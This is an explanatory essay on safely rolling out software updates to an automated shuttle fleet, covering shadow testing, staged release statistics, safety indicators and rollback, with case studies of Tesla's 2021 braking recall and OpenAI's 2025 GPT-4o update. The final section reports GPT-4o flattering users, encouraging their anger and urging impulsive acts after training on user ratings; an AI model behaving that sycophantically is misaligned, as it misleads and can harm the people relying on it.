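Once version 12 of the shuttle classifier has passed its release tests, the operator has to install it in 200 vehicles that carry passengers every day. Stored test images can't show how it will behave on each shuttle's computer, with a slightly dirty camera and next week's street conditions. The operator can learn some of this before version 12 controls anything, and can limit the harm from problems that appear later.

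### Running the candidate silently

In shadow running, the candidate processes the same images as the version in control, and the shuttle records the candidate's outputs without acting on them. The fleet encounters about 92 people on the ground in two weeks. A candidate that missed a quarter of them would miss about 23, compared with about five for the baseline, and the operator could reject it before it endangered anyone.

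Both versions have to fit on the shuttle's computer. If the candidate takes processing time from the version in control, the trial itself creates a hazard. The operator could instead record the images and run the candidate on them overnight at the depot, but then the operator wouldn't find out whether the candidate responds quickly enough on the road.

When the versions disagree, somebody also has to decide which was right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain why this can be difficult. If the shuttle drives on, the next few seconds usually show whether anyone was in the way, but if it brakes, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts then have to work out what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on how they model the movement of the shuttle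 and the people around it.

For the same reason, shadow running provides little evidence about the effects of the candidate's own decisions. If the candidate were in control and braked late, it would then receive different images from those the shuttle recorded, and the cyclist behind would react differently.

### Changing over

If a shuttle loads version 12 into a second copy of the classifier and its surrounding checks, software can switch between the copies without a noticeable gap, as the Safety Critical Systems Club notes. The second copy also protects against hardware faults. It would still be sensible to switch only when the shuttle is standing at a stop, because switching while it approaches a pedestrian could leave the tracking software with a mixture of detections from two versions.

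If there is only one copy, the update has to wait until the shuttle is parked and empty, with its brake on and engine off. Alternatively, the working group suggests allowing updates only in designated places such as a garage. Nobody should be able to drive the vehicle away until it has confirmed that the update succeeded.

Power can fail at any point, so the shuttle needs an order of work that always leaves it with one complete version. A common design divides the storage into two halves:

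| Step | If the power fails during this step |
|---|---|
| Write version 12 into the unused half | Version 11 starts, and the shuttle deletes the partial copy |
| Check the signature and hashes | Version 11 starts, and the shuttle repeats the check |
| Run a self-test on 50 stored images and compare the answers with those the developers recorded | Version 11 starts, and the shuttle repeats the test |
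| Change the setting that selects which half to start from | Either version 11 or version 12 starts, provided the hardware changes the setting in a single operation |
| Confirm that version 12 works, then raise the lowest version number the shuttle will accept | Version 12 starts, and the shuttle can still return to version 11 until the number changes |

The shuttle has to raise the number last, after testing version 12. If it raised the number first and version 12 then failed the test, its protection against old software would stop it from going back to version 11. The self-test should also cover the path from the camera to the brake command, because the classifier could give the right answers without them reaching the brakes.

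### Shuttles that miss the update

Suppose a shuttle has a 90% chance on any night of being parked, empty and connected for long enough to install the update. If the nights were independent, 20 shuttles would still need it after the first night, two after the second and probably none after the third. In practice the same few vehicles will keep missing it, such as one that spends its nights at a remote stop with poor reception. The working group warns about vehicles that go a long time without reaching a permitted state. The operator can set a deadline, after which the shuttle finishes its current trip and goes to the depot. The deadline might be a month for a minor improvement and the same evening for a dangerous flaw.

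Until then the fleet contains several versions. If shuttles have to predict one another's movements, the developers must test every pairing, including each version with itself. Two versions make three pairings and four make ten, so the operator has a good reason to finish one release before starting the next. Each decision record must also include the software version, as in the logging scheme that Salako and Muhammad describe. Without it, an operator that pools the fleet's driving hours will credit version 12 with hours that version 11 drove.

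### What the first stage can show

In a staged release, the operator installs the update on a few vehicles and adds more only if those behave acceptably. For example, the first stage might be 20 shuttles driving 500 hours each, which takes about nine weeks at eight hours a day. If they complete all 10,000 hours without a hazardous event, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the event rate at about 3 per 10,000 hours. At that rate, the full fleet of 200 shuttles, which drives 1,600 hours a day, would have an event about every two days. Nine weeks without an event therefore doesn't rule out an event rate that would be unacceptable across the full fleet.

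Consider a baseline that causes one hazardous miss every 20 days across the fleet, or one in 32,000 hours. Different candidates would have these chances of getting through the first stage without one:

| Candidate's rate of hazardous misses | Chance of 10,000 hours without one |
|---|---|
| Same as the baseline | 73% |
| Twice as high | 54% |
| Five times as high | 21% |
| Ten times as high | 4% |

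The first stage would probably expose a disastrous update, but it could easily miss a doubling of the event rate. A single event wouldn't prove that the candidate is worse, since the baseline would produce at least one event in 27% of such trials.

The operator can learn more from frequent, less serious events. If the baseline brakes hard for no reason once every 50 hours, it would do so about 200 times in 10,000 hours, and a candidate that did so 300 times would stand out. Researchers call such measures leading indicators, and counts of accidents lagging indicators. The operator still has to show that its leading indicators are related to accidents. It should also choose the 20 shuttles from different routes, including the hardest ones, because easy routes could make the candidate look safer than it is.

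### Deciding how fast to expand

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives staged release a mathematical basis. It starts from the difficulty of proving a very low accident rate. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as they are, a standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take the shuttle fleet about 60 years. Even an assessor who was already 90% confident that the vehicle was 100 times safer than American drivers would need 69 million miles without a death.

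Their alternative is a claim about a limited amount of future driving, such as a 90% chance that the fleet has no accident in the next year. The confidence horizon is the amount of future driving for which the chance of an accident stays below an agreed limit. The horizon grows as the fleet drives without an accident, but a larger fleet covers that amount of driving in fewer days.

The method uses conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only one or two beliefs about the unknown accident rate, and the method finds the least favourable probability distribution consistent with them. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete distribution, which engineers can rarely justify.

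A simple calculation of this kind shows how it would work for collisions. Before release, let the engineers be 90% confident that version 12 will practically never cause one, and let them assume nothing about the collision rate *λ* if they are wrong. After *n* hours without a collision, the chance of at least one in the next *t* hours is no more than the largest value, over all possible *λ*, of

0.1 × (e^(−*λn*) − e^(−*λ*(*n*+*t*))) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−*λn*)).

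A very high *λ* would almost certainly have caused a collision already, and a very low one is unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst case lies in between. After 10,000 hours without a collision, the chance of a collision in the next 10,000 hours is at most 2.6%. If the operator accepts a 5% chance, its horizon is about 31,000 hours. 20 shuttles would take about 194 days to run those hours, and the full fleet would take about 19. If the full fleet gets through those 19 days without a collision, the collision-free total rises to 41,000 hours and the next horizon is about 128,000 hours, or 80 days for the full fleet.

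The result depends heavily on the initial 90%. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, shows how much the other 10% can matter. If engineers claim a probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission, but there is a 10% chance that they are wrong and the true figure is 10⁻², the overall probability is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

This is 10,000 times what they claimed. Successful operation reduces this figure by making the bad case less likely.

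Bishop and colleagues assume that accidents on different trips, or different miles, are independent and equally likely. They consider this a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. A sudden freeze would break the assumption for the shuttles, because every vehicle would be driving on icy roads in the same week. The calculation also treats all *n* hours as hours of the same system, so strictly speaking each update resets *n* to zero.

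### How much the old record is worth

Discarding the old version's record seems wasteful if the new version differs only by a modest retraining. In Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, the link between the two is the assessor's confidence *c* that the new system is no worse than the old one. If the old system is known to fail on a proportion *p* of demands, the new system's expected failure rate before any testing is at most

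*cp* + (1 − *c*).

The second term is based on the worst case, in which a new system that is worse than the old one fails every time. With *p* = 1 in 10,000 and *c* = 99%, the bound is about 1 in 100. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt about whether the new system is worse, despite the old system's excellent record.

Direct testing quickly removes that extreme possibility. Applying the same conservative reasoning after a number of failure-free tests gives these bounds on the expected failure rate:

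| Failure-free tests of the new version | 99% confident it is no worse | 50% confident it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00038 |

With 99% confidence, 1,000 tests bring the bound almost down to the old system's rate, but with 50% confidence the bound is still nearly four times that rate. The old record is therefore useful only to an assessor with good grounds for believing that the update did no harm. Those grounds are easier to find when engineers have corrected one faulty line in a conventional program than when they have retrained a classifier. A release test at 5% significance doesn't supply the value of *c*, because it limits how often bad updates pass without giving the probability that a particular update is good.

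Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new version gives optimistic results, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old system never fails and a 10% chance that it fails one time in ten. In the bad case, the new version fails only one time in 1,000. After 1,000 successful tests, an assessor who started from the old distribution would rule out the bad case and expect almost no failures. But the update made the fault much easier for testing to miss. A system that fails one time in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and the correct expected failure rate is about 4 in 100,000.

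In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao calculate how much old evidence counts after operating conditions change. They consider an automated vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the vehicle fails in no more than 1 scenario in 10,000. They then ask how confident an assessor can be that the vehicle's summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

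After 200 successful summer scenarios, the figure is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 successful winter scenarios. Those winter scenarios have the same effect as about 120 more summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer is no worse than winter.

The shuttle operator can't use this exchange rate for version 12, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the vehicle's software fixed and leave software updates to future work. The failure rate of a real fleet is also never known exactly, which complicates the use of version 11's record. For now, it is safest to use that record to help decide how large the first stage should be, and to base the case for the full fleet mainly on version 12's own tests and driving.

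### Watching the new version in service

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes safety performance indicators as a known way to monitor whether the claims in a safety case still hold after deployment. The operator should choose the claim first and then look for a measurement, because it is easy to fill a screen with figures that nobody has connected to a hazard. A few invented examples for the shuttles are:

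| Claim | Indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier detects people on the ground | Confirmed misses, found by reviewing scenes where only the laser scanner detected something | Review at 15 a month; lower speed limit at 19 |
| False alarms do not endanger passengers | Hard stops with nothing in the path | Return to the previous version if the rate doubles |
| The streets resemble the test images | Share of images that a detector marks as unfamiliar | Collect and label new images; suspend affected routes if errors also rise |

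The thresholds in the first row are a trade-off between delay and false alarms. With 200 encounters a month and a miss rate of 5%, the fleet should average ten misses a month. Chance alone will produce 15 or more in a month about once a year, and 19 or more about once in 12 years. If the miss rate jumped to 25%, the count would reach 19 in about 12 days. If it rose only to 7.5%, it would take more than five months on average to see a monthly count of 19, but less than two to see one of 15. An operator that starts a review at 15 misses and imposes a restriction at 19 can respond early without slowing the fleet every year because of a false alarm.

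Indicators also need detailed records. Salako and Muhammad give an example log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only the total of four failures, an assessor wouldn't know how many were dangerous. They find that even assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

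Drift is a gradual change in a model's inputs, or in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for recognising inputs unlike those a model learned from. The paper distinguishes several reasons why a model might be unreliable on an input. The input may be outside the system's intended environment, such as a Chinese road sign for a vehicle built for Europe. It may belong to that environment but have too few examples in the training data, such as a rare European sign. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that appeared often enough in the training data.

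A detector's warning about a single image is weak evidence when unfamiliar images are rare. If a detector marks 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly marks 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about 2% of its warnings are correct. The daily share of marked images is more useful. If the operator checks 10,000 independent images a day, a rise from 5% to 8% would be far too large to be explained by chance, and would show within a day that something had changed. The operator would still have to find out whether the classifier was making more mistakes.

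These detectors miss faults introduced by an update if they examine only the model's inputs. If version 12 has started missing people on the ground, the images still look the same as they did the day before. The operator therefore has to compare the model's outputs as well, such as the number of people detected per hour at the same stops before and after installation. The operator may also need to reset the detector, because retraining changes which images the model has learned from.

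Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that specifies what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its effect and how to correct the problem. The shuttle operator could let the control room lower speeds at once but require a new safety review before anyone raises them again. If the cause undermines a claim in the safety case, or the fix falls outside an approved change plan, the operator also has to revise the safety argument and may need the regulator's approval.

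### Going back, and when not to

The working group considers returning to the last known good version the most suitable response to many failed updates. The shuttle must still have that version, which it does if its storage has two halves. If rollback protection already blocks version 11, the operator has to re-release version 11's weights as version 13. It can prepare and sign this package before releasing version 12, and keep it under the same two-person control. Reversing an update is itself an adaptation, so someone with the authority to order it needs to be available at any hour.

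The developers should test the return journey too, including the reversal of any changes they made to the tracking software to suit version 12.

Reverting a faulty update is the wrong response if the previous version had a more serious fault. Suppose developers released version 12 of a vehicle's software because version 11 sometimes failed to recognise people in dark raincoats, but version 12 brakes hard for puddles. Returning to version 11 would stop the false braking but again endanger pedestrians the software fails to recognise. The Safety Critical Systems Club therefore wants every system to have a safe state that it can maintain for a considerable period.

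Stopping in the road doesn't qualify, because other traffic has to get past and passengers may step out into it. A shuttle parked in a bay with its brakes on can stay there for days, if there are enough bays. An operator with room for 120 vehicles at its depot can't park a fleet of 200 this way. It might keep some running at 10 km/h with an attendant on board, after checking that this controls both faults.

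Other systems have different safe states. A hospital can switch off the program that moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue and have radiologists read the images in order of arrival for as long as staffing allows. An aircraft in flight needs a simpler controller that can land it.

### Tesla's braking update, October 2021

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes a faulty update to the company's Full Self-Driving (Beta) system. Tesla sent the update to drivers in the early-access programme late on Saturday 23 October. On Sunday morning, drivers began reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking, which could lead to a rear-end collision.

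The fault appeared when a car woke from either of two standby modes in which one of its two computer chips was in sleep mode. Communication between the chips could fail, and the neural networks that process video then ran less consistently than they should. When other vehicles were nearby, this could produce false readings of negative speed, which triggered the warnings and the brakes.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it disabled collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers had reproduced the fault, found the cause and written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, then turned the braking functions back on in cars that had installed it. On Tuesday Tesla decided on a formal recall, which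 eventually covered 11,728 vehicles. It received 39 reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

Disabling emergency braking was a reasonable temporary measure because each car had a human driver. A driverless shuttle without its pedestrian detection would have had to stop.

Tesla responded quickly. In its original filing on 29 October, it reported that all but 17 of the 11,704 vehicles then included had the correction. Every vehicle had it by 12 November.

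A test that woke the car from each standby mode with other vehicles nearby would probably have caught the fault, since the engineers could reproduce it reliably the same day. Tests of the networks on stored video might have missed it, because Tesla traced the cause to communication between the chips. A self-test after every wake-up could also have checked that the networks were running at the proper rate.

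A smaller first stage would have exposed fewer drivers, but might not have revealed the problem. There was only about one report for every 300 cars. If each report came from a different car and all cars were equally likely to be the subject of one, a trial on 100 cars would have had a 28% chance of producing at least one report over the same period, and a trial on 1,000 cars a 96% chance. The smaller trial would have been much more informative if the cars had automatically recorded unexplained braking, instead of the trial relying on customer complaints.

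### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review. The company acknowledged that the behaviour raised safety concerns, including about mental health. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

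The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

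OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The change to the instructions worked as a temporary restriction, but it was also another adaptation made under pressure.

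A sycophancy test with a pass mark fixed in advance is the check most likely to have stopped this release. More A/B testing would probably not have helped, because users often like agreeable answers. A larger trial would have measured the model's popularity more precisely without showing that the popularity was part of the problem. Staff recognised the fault within three days of the release starting, so a slower release would have given them time to notice it while fewer people were using the new version.

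OpenAI afterwards said it was willing to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before release and, in some cases, to run an extra trial with volunteers. Being willing to block a launch is the more important change, because volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as the people in the A/B tests did.
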